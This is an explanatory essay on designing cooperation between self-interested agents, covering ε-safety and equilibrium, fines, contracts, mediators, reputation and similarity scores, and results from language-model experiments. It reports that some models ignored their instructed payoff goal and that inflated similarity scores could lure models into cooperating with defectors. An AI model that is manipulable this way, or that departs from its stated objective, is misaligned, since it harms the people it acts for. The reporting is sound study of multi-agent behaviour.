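# Making cooperation an equilibrium or accepting nearly safe policies: two approaches to cooperation between self-interested agents

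## The cooperation problem and what "stable" and "safe" mean

A social dilemma is a game in which joint cooperation gives the highest total payoff, but an individual may gain, or avoid a loss, by not cooperating. Fishing crews that share a fishery face one, as do drivers who share a road network. Designers of software agents face the same problem, because an agent often has to deal with others that its designer does not control. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which may meet vehicles driven by humans or by another company's software. A car that always gives way would do well among cars that do the same, but others on the road could take advantage of it.

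Designers can change the setting (the payoffs, the rules, what the agents know, or how they learn) until cooperation becomes a stable choice for a self-interested agent. Alternatively, they can leave the setting alone and build an agent that cooperates while limiting how much it can lose. "Stable" and "safe" both have exact meanings in game theory, and a policy can have either property without the other.

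### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, at the same moment and without seeing the other's choice. Four letters name the payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. With the values that Roman and colleagues use, the player choosing the row receives:

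| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3/4 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 1 | P = 1/4 |

The game is symmetric, so the same table applies to both players. A player gets 1/4 more by defecting, whatever the other does: 1 instead of 3/4 if the other cooperates, and 1/4 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1/4 each, though they would have gotten 3/4 each if both had cooperated.

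Stag Hunt has a different difficulty. Catching a stag takes two hunters, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag counts as cooperating.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | T = 3/4 | P = 1/4 |

Here neither hunter has a reason to abandon a partner who goes for the stag, since 1 beats 3/4. But a hunter who expects the other to go for hare does better with hare too, and with these numbers stag is the better bet only if the other hunter goes for stag more than half the time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) contrasts the two games by fixing one player's choice and finding the other's best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is to defect in both cases, so solving the game requires no theory of equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, the best response depends on which choice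 is fixed.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a team of agents under one shared reward. This training did not improve cooperation uniformly in their collective-action experiments, where cooperation varied with incentives and enforcement.

Roman and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. Game theorists often call T > R "greed" (a player gains by betraying a cooperator) and P > S "fear" (a player loses by trusting a defector). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while Stag Hunt has only fear.

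### Equilibrium and safety

Write σᵢ for the strategy of player i, which may be mixed, meaning that the player picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against given strategies of the others:

BRᵢ(σ₋ᵢ) = arg max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies σ\*, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by deviating alone. An ε-equilibrium loosens this by a margin. No player gains more than ε by deviating alone:

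uᵢ(σ\*) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ\*) − ε, for every player i and every strategy σᵢ

Both definitions hold the other players fixed. They therefore give an agent no assurance about what happens if the others do something else, and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, objects to equilibrium as a guide for designers on exactly this ground. His alternative starts from the safety value, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do (the maximin value, in older terminology):

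vᵢ = max over σᵢ of [ min over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

A policy, which is the machine-learning word for a strategy, is ε-safe if it never falls more than ε below that value in expectation:

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ − ε, for every σ₋ᵢ

A policy with ε = 0 is fully safe. In repeated play, ε bounds the total loss over the interaction unless it is stated per round. Whether a policy is safe doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, whereas whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium depends on everyone's.

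Tennenholtz borrows a small game from the economist Robert Aumann that shows how much the difference can matter. Player 1 gets 2 or 4 from the top row, depending on whether player 2 chooses the left or right column, and 6 or 0 from the bottom row. In the only equilibrium, both players choose by a fair coin flip, and player 1 expects 3. But player 1's coin flip leaves player 2 indifferent between the columns, so player 2 can always choose the right one without lowering its own payoff. Player 1's expected payoff then drops to 2. If player 1 instead plays the top row with probability 3/4, it expects 3, the same as in equilibrium, whatever player 2 does.

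In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium strategies and fully safe strategies are the same, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The approximate versions are also close, since two ε-safe strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium and each strategy in an ε-equilibrium is 2ε-safe. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, points out that "ε-safe" was used only for two-player zero-sum games. Social dilemmas are not zero-sum, so the term loses this connection to equilibrium when applied to them.

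### The contrast that Roman and colleagues draw

According to Roman and colleagues, earlier methods achieve cooperation by changing the context until cooperation is an equilibrium, or at least a stable point of training. Their own method leaves the context unchanged and accepts policies that are "only near equilibrium, in that they are ε-safe". The basic version of their agent starts with no allowance for loss and builds one up from what it wins above the safety value.

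"Context" in this statement includes both the deployed game, which the agent plays once it is in use, and the training context, the conditions under which it learned its policy. A designer can change either without the other. DRIVE, the method from *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), changes the payoffs. It in effect swaps T and S, so in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example a player who defects on a cooperator would get 0 and the cooperator would get 1. This removes both greed and fear and makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), Roman and colleagues' leading example, keeps T, R, P and S unchanged and trains an agent with a model of how its opponent learns.

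Describing policies as "near equilibrium, in that they are ε-safe" suggests that being ε-safe makes a policy near equilibrium. That is true in one round of the running game, but it may not be true in general.

### Where the two properties meet and where they part

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability α has an expected payoff of 1 − α/4 against a cooperator and 1/4 − α/4 against a defector. The defector is the worst case, so the most a player can guarantee is v = 1/4, and only by always defecting (α = 0). Always defecting is therefore the only fully safe policy, and a policy is ε-safe exactly when α ≤ 4ε.

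For stability, suppose the other player cooperates with probability β. By switching to outright defection, the first player gains

α [ β(T − R) + (1 − β)(P − S) ]

Since T − R and P − S are both 1/4, the gain is α/4 whatever β is. A pair of policies is therefore an ε-equilibrium exactly when both players cooperate with probability at most 4ε, which is also the condition for both policies to be ε-safe. When ε = 0, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Full cooperation requires ε to be at least 1/4 under either condition.

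The match depends on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán uses the more common T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and finds that mutual cooperation is an ε-equilibrium only for ε of 2 or more. But a cooperator in that game risks only 1, the difference between P and S. Mutual cooperation's distance from equilibrium measures greed, while a cooperator's distance from safety measures fear, and one can be much larger than the other.

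Making cooperation an equilibrium does not by itself make it safe, as Stag Hunt shows. The game has fear without greed. Both hunting stag is an exact equilibrium (ε = 0), because a hunter who switches to hare alone drops from 1 to 3/4. But a stag hunter could get 0, whereas hare guarantees 1/4, so each hunter risks 1/4 by hunting stag. A cooperator risks the same amount in the Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example.

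The same example is a counterexample to a claim by Roman and colleagues that connects the two properties. They state that in any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, some ε-safe strategy lies within ε of any equilibrium strategy. For ε = 1/10, any strategy within 1/10 of the equilibrium strategy "always hunt stag" hunts stag at least nine times in ten. Against a hare hunter, it falls at least 0.225 short of the safety value, more than twice the allowed loss. Their proof measures the loss against an opponent who plays its own best response, but ε-safety has to hold against every opponent. (The step would be valid in a zero-sum game, where the opponent's best response is also the most damaging one.) The safety of the agent they go on to build does not depend on this result, because it comes from the agent's initial worst-case belief about its opponent.

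Chicken has greed without fear. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Swerving is fully safe because it guarantees at least 1, and no strategy can guarantee more against an opponent who goes straight. But both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by going straight. These payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma, with swerving as cooperation, so full safety in this dilemma requires cooperating every time. Roman and colleagues write that perfect safety would require only defection, which is true of the two games they study but not of social dilemmas in general.

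Ganzfried's version of Chicken has a worse crash. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. Against someone who always goes straight, that strategy averages −1.9, while always swerving gets −1. Ganzfried proposes a compromise in which a player assumes that, with some chosen probability, the opponent is trying to harm it and is otherwise self-interested. In this game, the equilibrium strategy remains a good response until that probability reaches 0.1, and above that the driver should always swerve.

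### How far "near equilibrium" can be

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, but the players may behave nothing like those in an exact equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the running game is a 1/4-equilibrium, yet it is as far as possible from mutual defection, the only exact equilibrium. For smaller ε, two players who each cooperate with probability 4ε form an ε-equilibrium at distance 4ε from mutual defection. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) contains a similar two-by-two game, in which an ε-equilibrium lies at distance ε/ε₀ from the only exact one, for a constant ε₀, so a smaller ε₀ means a greater distance for the same ε.

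*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) proves that in games with three or more players, even when ε is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game, an ε-equilibrium can differ from any exact equilibrium by almost 1, the largest possible amount, in the probability it gives to some action. For two-player games, the paper proves that for any given distance, there is an ε small enough that every ε-equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact one, although the required ε depends on the game.

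So we can predict little about how an agent will act from the size of ε alone. In one round of the running game, an allowance of 1/20 lets a player cooperate one time in five, and in repeated play the same allowance can permit much more cooperation. A designer who reports a small ε should also report whether it limits the gain from deviating or the loss against a hostile opponent.

The case for either approach depends on how long the agents will interact, what they can see of each other's play, who controls the setting, and which opponents will appear in it. It also depends on how much payoff and robustness the designer is willing to give up.

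## Changing the game that agents play

The operator of a marketplace, a road network or a shared computing cluster sets the rules for the agents that use it, but usually has no say in what those agents want. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde argues for changing the game for this reason. Agents on a shared platform come from different companies and serve users with different goals. A company could train its own agent to be generous, but it can't count on the others to do the same, and generosity that lowers an agent's payoff may not last once users start picking the agents that earn the most. A rule that puts cooperation in each agent's own interest works on selfish agents too. Such a rule should work better as agents reason better, since an agent that gets better at pursuing its own interest should also get better at seeing when cooperation serves it.

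### A fine for defecting

Suppose that the two players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which a player who defects on a cooperator pays that cooperator an amount τ. The player choosing the row now receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4 | τ |
| **Defect** | 1 − τ | 1/4 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3/4 > 1 − τ, and against a defector if τ > 1/4. Both conditions reduce to τ > 1/4, which makes cooperation dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium, and neither player pays the fine in it because neither has defected on a cooperator. With other payoffs, τ has to exceed both T − R (greed) and P − S (fear). In the common version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it has to be more than 2.

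The contract also raises a cooperator's guaranteed payoff from 0 to the smaller of τ and 3/4. With τ = 1/2, that is twice the old safety value of 1/4. Always cooperating becomes the only fully safe policy, so a designer who can enforce this contract doesn't have to trade safety for cooperation.

The fine deters defection only if defectors are likely enough to pay it. If a defector pays with probability q, the expected fine is qτ, and cooperation requires qτ > 1/4. A fine of 1/2 therefore stops working once half of all defectors avoid paying. A larger fine can make up for unreliable enforcement, but if enforcement fails altogether, the cooperator gets 0 again.

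The players also have to agree to the contract. If it binds only when both sign, a cautious player can sign, then cooperate if the contract takes effect and defect if it doesn't. This plan still guarantees at least the old 1/4, so signing carries no risk here.

### What it costs to change the payoffs

An outsider who wants two players to cooperate may have no power to fine them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a sponsor who can only promise extra payments that depend on the actions it observes. The players have to believe the promises, and the promises have to make the desired action dominant for each player. The price k is what the sponsor pays out when everyone complies. For a desired combination of actions z in a finite game, the lowest possible price is

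k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [ uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z) ]

Each term is what player i would gain by deviating alone. In the running game, each player would gain 1/4 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so the price is 1/2. The sponsor promises a cooperator 1/4 if the other player also cooperates, and slightly more than 1/4 if the other player defects. By paying 1/2, the sponsor raises the players' joint payoff from 1/2 to 3/2.

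Under the formula, the ε of an ε-equilibrium is the amount the sponsor has to pay each player. Mutual cooperation in this game is a 1/4-equilibrium, so the sponsor has to pay each player 1/4. An exact equilibrium costs the sponsor nothing. In Stag Hunt, the sponsor can promise a little more than 1/4 to any hunter who goes for stag while the other goes for hare. Stag is then dominant, a stag hunter is sure of more than hare would guarantee, and the sponsor never pays as long as both hunt stag. A credible promise is enough to remove a player's fear that the other won't cooperate, but the sponsor has to pay every time to offset the temptation to exploit a cooperating player.

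Players can also finance the change themselves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, have each player commit, before play begins, to hand over a fixed share of whatever it earns. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is the running game with all payoffs multiplied by four. If each player keeps a share s of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other, then in the units of the running game:

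- against a cooperator, defecting yields s and cooperating yields 3/4;
- against a defector, defecting yields 1/4 and cooperating yields 1 − s.

Cooperation is dominant whenever s is below 3/4. A cooperator who meets a defector gets 1/4, the old safety value, when s is 3/4, and more when s is lower. So, as with the fine, any s that makes cooperation dominant also makes it safe.

In Stag Hunt each player may keep at most 2/3 of their payoff, because an abandoned stag hunter can be compensated only from the hare hunter's 3/4 and needs a third of it to be no worse off. By this measure Stag Hunt is harder to fix than the Prisoner's Dilemma, although a sponsor could fix it without paying anything.

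When the benefit of cooperating spreads evenly over everyone else, each player can keep a smaller share of its payoff as the group grows. Willis and colleagues' formula gives this share as 3/(n + 2) for n players, which is three-fifths for three players and a quarter for ten. If each player's payoff depends on just one other player, each can send its whole contribution to that player and keep 3/4 of its payoff, however large the group is.

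Consent is harder to get in Chicken. A driver who expects the other to swerve can get 4 by going straight but only 3 under the agreement, so it has no reason to sign. Willis and colleagues accept that no transfer agreement in such a game is rational for every belief a player might hold. They also leave open how agreements would be enforced, though they mention courts, self-executing "smart contracts" and programs that inspect each other's code before they play.

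### Contracts between learning agents

In a game with many steps, nobody can work out the right fine from a two-by-two table. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let the agents work out the terms. One agent proposes a contract that specifies payments between agents, which depend on the state of the game and the agents' actions. The contract may also include a payment on signing. If any agent refuses, the game stays the same. If all accept, each agent can still act as it likes, but the payments change its reward.

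The paper's main theorem is that if the available contracts are rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, so no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. The gains may all go to the proposer, though, because it needs to offer the others only what they would get without a contract. In the running game, refusing is worth 1/4, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of up to 1/2 and finish with 5/4, more than it could get by defecting on a cooperator. If two or more agents can make proposals, an efficient result is no longer guaranteed.

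Christoffersen and colleagues then trained groups of two, four and eight agents by reinforcement learning. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, they used three simulated environments. In one, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, but removing it earns no direct reward. Agents that could sign contracts reached the best possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all three group sizes. Agents trained separately and agents that could reward each other without a binding agreement both did far worse.

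Standard training worked poorly with contracts in Cleanup with four and eight agents, possibly because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. To fix this, the researchers first trained the agents under randomly drawn contracts, and only then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. With this change, contracting matched or beat a central controller trained to maximise the total in all three environments, except in the two-agent version of Harvest, where apples are so plentiful that there is hardly a dilemma. But the agents had to settle only a single number in each contract, such as the payment per piece of waste, which is easier than inventing a good contract. The researchers had written the rest by hand.

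### When nobody can see who made the effort

A contract can fine agents for defecting only if there is a record of who defected. If effort is invisible, the contract can only divide up the result. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests language models in such a setting. An agent can earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own, or search, at a cost k, for a hidden danger that threatens another agent's decision. Uncovering the danger brings the team a bonus of 1, of which the agent receives a share α. Searching is in the agent's own interest only if α > 0.35 + k.

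Several models followed this boundary closely. Nemotron-3 Ultra searched in none of the 405 decisions in which searching would have lowered its net payoff by 0.05, and in 404 of the 405 in which searching would have raised it by 0.05. GPT-5.6 Sol's search rate rose from 0% to 100% over the same interval. This is very strong evidence that designers can steer such agents through payoffs, since a tiny change in reward reversed what they did. Fable 5, however, searched in 97.9% of the decisions in which searching lowered its payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. A platform that rewards such a model for cooperating would have gotten the same cooperation without the reward.

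Because the two agents' shares can't add up to more than 1, the same boundary implies that both can have a reason to search only if k is below 0.15. Yet searching is worthwhile for the pair as long as k is below 0.30. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, no division of the bonus gives both agents a reason to search. This problem arises because effort is invisible, and a contract that could reward the search itself would solve it.

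### Mediators, records and similarity scores

Some changes to the game, such as adding a mediator, need no payments between players. A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the running game, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then gets 3/4 if the other delegates too, 1/4 if the other defects directly, and 1 if the other cooperates directly. Defecting directly would yield 1/4, 1/4 and 1 in the same three cases. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting directly, and it is better when the other player delegates. It is also fully safe, because it guarantees the original game's safety value of 1/4. However, the players have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

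Reputation systems work for agents that keep meeting new partners. Each agent sees its current partner's past actions and can refuse to cooperate with one that has a history of defecting. But refusing looks like defecting. If Ann defects on Bob because he is a known cheat, Carol, who sees only Ann's record, can't tell whether Ann deserves punishment.

One solution is to give everyone a good label at the start, which they lose only by defecting on a partner with a good label. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones. To work out Ann's label, Carol needs to know about Ann's partners, their partners, and so on. Reputation also protects cooperators less than an enforced fine or a mediator does. Someone who cooperates with a defector whose label is still good gets 0, and others punish the defector only later.

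An agent could also base its choice on how similar its partner is to itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy that receives a single number, the measured difference between the two policies, and cooperates if that number is at or below a threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The paper's worked example uses the running game's payoffs multiplied by four.

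If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount d. It then defects with probability 2d, because its threshold has fallen and the measured difference has grown. The other player defects with probability d. In the running game, the first player gains 2d × 1/4 from its own defections and loses d × 3/4 from the other's, so lowering its threshold leaves it worse off.

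This equilibrium is not fully safe. An opponent with a threshold of 1/2 never cooperates, but the policy with a threshold of 1 cooperates with it half the time and averages 1/8, half the safety value. The opponent gets 5/8, less than the 3/4 it would get by matching thresholds, so only a hostile or mistaken opponent would play this way. Fines and mediators can protect a cooperator from such opponents, while a similarity score may only give them a reason to behave better.

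### CoopEval

In theory, all these mechanisms can support cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves this for contracts, mediation, reputation and repetition (where the same players meet again and can retaliate). If a one-round game has a Nash equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other combination of actions would, adding any of these mechanisms creates a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the better payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds. In each proof, players do their part in the better outcome unless someone deviates, after which everyone plays the original equilibrium.

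The researchers then tested how much of this language models achieve. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which makes six models in their count. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played every combination of opponents in four games:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a three-player public goods game, where contributions grow by half and are then shared equally;
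- a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers each do better by slightly undercutting the other.

For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players voted to select one. The scores below are scaled so that universal defection is 0 and full cooperation is 1. The right-hand column comes from a 1,000-step simulation of selection (replicator dynamics), in which models that earn more than average become a larger share of the population.

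| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.227 | – |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. All the mechanisms helped, but by very different amounts. The ranking of mediation and repetition is uncertain, because their margins of error (0.08 and 0.14) are large compared with the gap between them. Tewolde also cautions that the scores reflect particular implementations of the mechanisms. In the reputation systems, for example, the models had no way to agree on how to interpret a record.

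Selection made cooperation rarer when there was no mechanism, since it eliminated GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection made cooperation almost universal. This is the best evidence for the claim that a well-designed game doesn't depend on its players' goodwill. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were. The models didn't learn, and nobody had built one to exploit the others, so it is weak evidence of how well the mechanisms would work against a determined adversary.

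The average for contracts also combines very different scores. The non-reasoning Gemini scored 1.138, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude scored 0.557. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.846 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. The margin of error was 0.62, so a few bad deals may explain this result. The fine in the running example makes cooperation safe because of its specific terms, and a player who accepts worse terms can end up with less than it was guaranteed without a contract.

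### Scores that measure nothing

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extended this line of work by giving nine language models a score for how similar each model was to its opponent in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

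Under the threshold policies above, the choice of policy affects the score, so cooperating is a best response in the ordinary sense. In this experiment, the score is fixed before the model chooses, and defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Cooperation makes sense only to an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, a view known as evidential decision theory. If such an agent believes that the other would switch along with it with probability b, its expected payoff from abandoning mutual cooperation in the running game is b/4 + (1 − b). This is less than the 3/4 it gets from mutual cooperation when b exceeds 1/3. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect at any b.

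Even on the evidential view, the score has to measure something relevant. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the scores came from decision problems, a personality test or coin tosses, and the source made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random scores as noise, and at a score of 100% one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds.

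Who did the scoring mattered more. When the researchers scored the similarity of pairs of models by how often their answers agreed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the models almost always defected and achieved about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the models rated each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, their similarity scores were far higher and they achieved about 62%. Anyone who can inflate such a score can probably get these models to cooperate with an agent that will defect against them.

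### Why an available equilibrium may go unplayed

Adding a cooperative equilibrium to a game does not usually remove the uncooperative one. A player gains nothing by delegating to the mediator if nobody else does. In repeated play, the best response to players who always defect is to always defect too. Tewolde and colleagues point out that refusing every contract and defecting remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium in their setup.

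The same problem seems to affect the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, which is supposed to rule out such outcomes. In their definition, all agents vote at once, and the contract takes effect only if all vote yes. If everyone always votes no, a single agent cannot change the result by voting yes and so has no reason to. The theorem therefore appears to need a further assumption, such as that agents vote as if their own vote were decisive.

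This is why Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only when cooperation is dominant. An agent with a dominant action doesn't have to predict what the others will do or agree with them on which equilibrium to play. Dominance may also partly explain why contracts did best in CoopEval. Cooperation was at least weakly dominant (never worse, and sometimes better) under 81% of the contracts that models proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% of those for the public goods game.

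Agents can also fail to understand the game they are in. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was dominant but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in how easily agents can use them to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas agents have to interpret a reputation record. That would explain why the longer record, which the equilibrium proof relies on, produced less cooperation than the shorter one.

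Changing the game can make cooperation an equilibrium, but agents that learn by trial and error may never reach it. Oesterheld and colleagues started pairs of neural networks from random settings and let each repeatedly adapt to the other, with the similarity score available throughout. The networks generally ended up defecting, because two untrained policies have little in common and so neither gains much by cooperating with similar policies. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only after the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect on random policies.

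## Changing only the conditions of training

A designer who cannot change the deployed game may still control how an agent learns to play it. During training, the designer can add rewards that the deployed game lacks, choose the partners an agent practises with, or build in assumptions about how those partners learn. The agent then plays the deployed game with the policy it has learned. If that policy is part of an equilibrium of the deployed game, a self-interested agent has no reason to abandon it. If the policy was stable only under the training conditions, cooperation may disappear as soon as someone optimises the agent for the deployed game's payoffs.

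### The equilibria that ordinary learners miss

Training cannot make cooperation an equilibrium of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting always increases a player's payoff by 1/4. Most methods therefore train agents for repeated play. Tit-for-tat, the best-known policy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action.

Suppose that after each round of the running game, another round follows with probability γ. A player who defects forever against tit-for-tat gains 1/4 once and loses 1/2 in every later round. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1/4 and loses 3/4 in the next round. If γ is at least 1/3, neither plan increases the player's expected total payoff, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium.

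Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) write in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that the pair is not an equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But tit-for-tat also cooperates in every round against itself and earns exactly as much, so it is a best response too. Subgame perfection fails because after one accidental defection, the two players take turns exploiting each other and average about 1/2 in a long game. A player who let the defection pass would get 3/4, so the threat to retaliate isn't credible.

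Always defecting is an equilibrium for any γ, and independent learners usually converge to it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of "naive" learners, each of which treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. The pairs averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, where mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation gives −1.

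A formula in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) helps to explain this. The paper defines a player's degree of reciprocity as how much more likely it is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. In the running game, a player that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1/4 and raises its partner's by 3/4. In a long game, it therefore gains from cooperating only if its partner's degree of reciprocity is above 1/3. Randomly initialized policies have a degree of reciprocity of zero on average, so most learners first learn to cooperate less.

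### Guilt and envy as training rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to solve this problem by adding penalties for unequal payoffs. They took the formula from behavioural economics. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, the training reward of player i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

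The number α sets the penalty for earning less than others, which works like envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, which works like guilt. In the running game, the player choosing the row would receive:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4 | −α |
| **Defect** | 1 − β | 1/4 |

If β is above 1/4, cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Defecting is still the best response to a defector, and envy strengthens that incentive. Guilt therefore removes greed but leaves fear, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt. A fine paid to the cheated player removes both greed and fear.

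In games with many steps, players collect rewards at different times, so a comparison at any one moment would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ helps to set how fast old rewards fade. Each agent could see everyone's totals.

The researchers trained groups of five agents in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the contract experiments, and in Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples and never return to an area the agents have stripped. Agents could also fine each other, which took 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from that of the agent fined. Guilt worked well in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. Envy did not help there, since fining a free-rider doesn't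 make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could stop the others from overharvesting by fining them. The group lost a large amount of reward to these fines.

When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy penalty, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalties help partly by giving an agent immediate feedback on behaviour whose harmful effects come much later.

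Guilty agents in Cleanup are not in an equilibrium of the real game. The researchers' measurements show that an agent earns more by free-riding than by cleaning, as long as some of the others clean. The agents clean because of a penalty that exists only in their training reward. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", and guilt works only if most of the group feels it. The envious agent in Harvest is a less clear case. Restraint may be a best response to the threat of a fine of 50, but the agent that imposes the fines might earn more if it stopped.

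### Training two policies and a rule for switching

Another option is to build reciprocity into the agent by hand. But in a game with many steps, the rule "copy the other player's last action" has no obvious meaning, because no single action counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), starts by training two policies in self-play, where an agent practises against a copy of itself. Each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards when the cooperative policy is trained, and only its own reward when the defecting policy is trained.

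When the agent is deployed, it starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of what its partner has gained by cheating:

1. At each step, the agent estimates how much more the partner will earn from the action it took than from the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. It does this by simulating many copies of the game from both actions, with both players cooperating afterwards.
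2. It adds the difference to the partner's debt.
3. When the debt passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It picks k so that the partner loses more than α times the debt, where α is greater than 1.
4. It then clears the debt and returns to cooperation.

In the running game, a partner that defects on a cooperator gains 1/4, and each round of mutual defection gives it 1/2 less than mutual cooperation would. If the threshold is below 1/4 and α = 3, the partner has to lose more than 3/4, so the agent defects for two rounds.

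The amTFT agent judges its partner by results, so it tolerates unfamiliar actions that do no harm. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared it with a "grim" agent that defects forever once its partner takes an action that the cooperative policy wouldn't have chosen. Their main test was Coins, a small grid game in which a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 of two unconditional cooperators. Two grim agents averaged 2, the same as two defectors, because harmless differences in behaviour triggered permanent defection.

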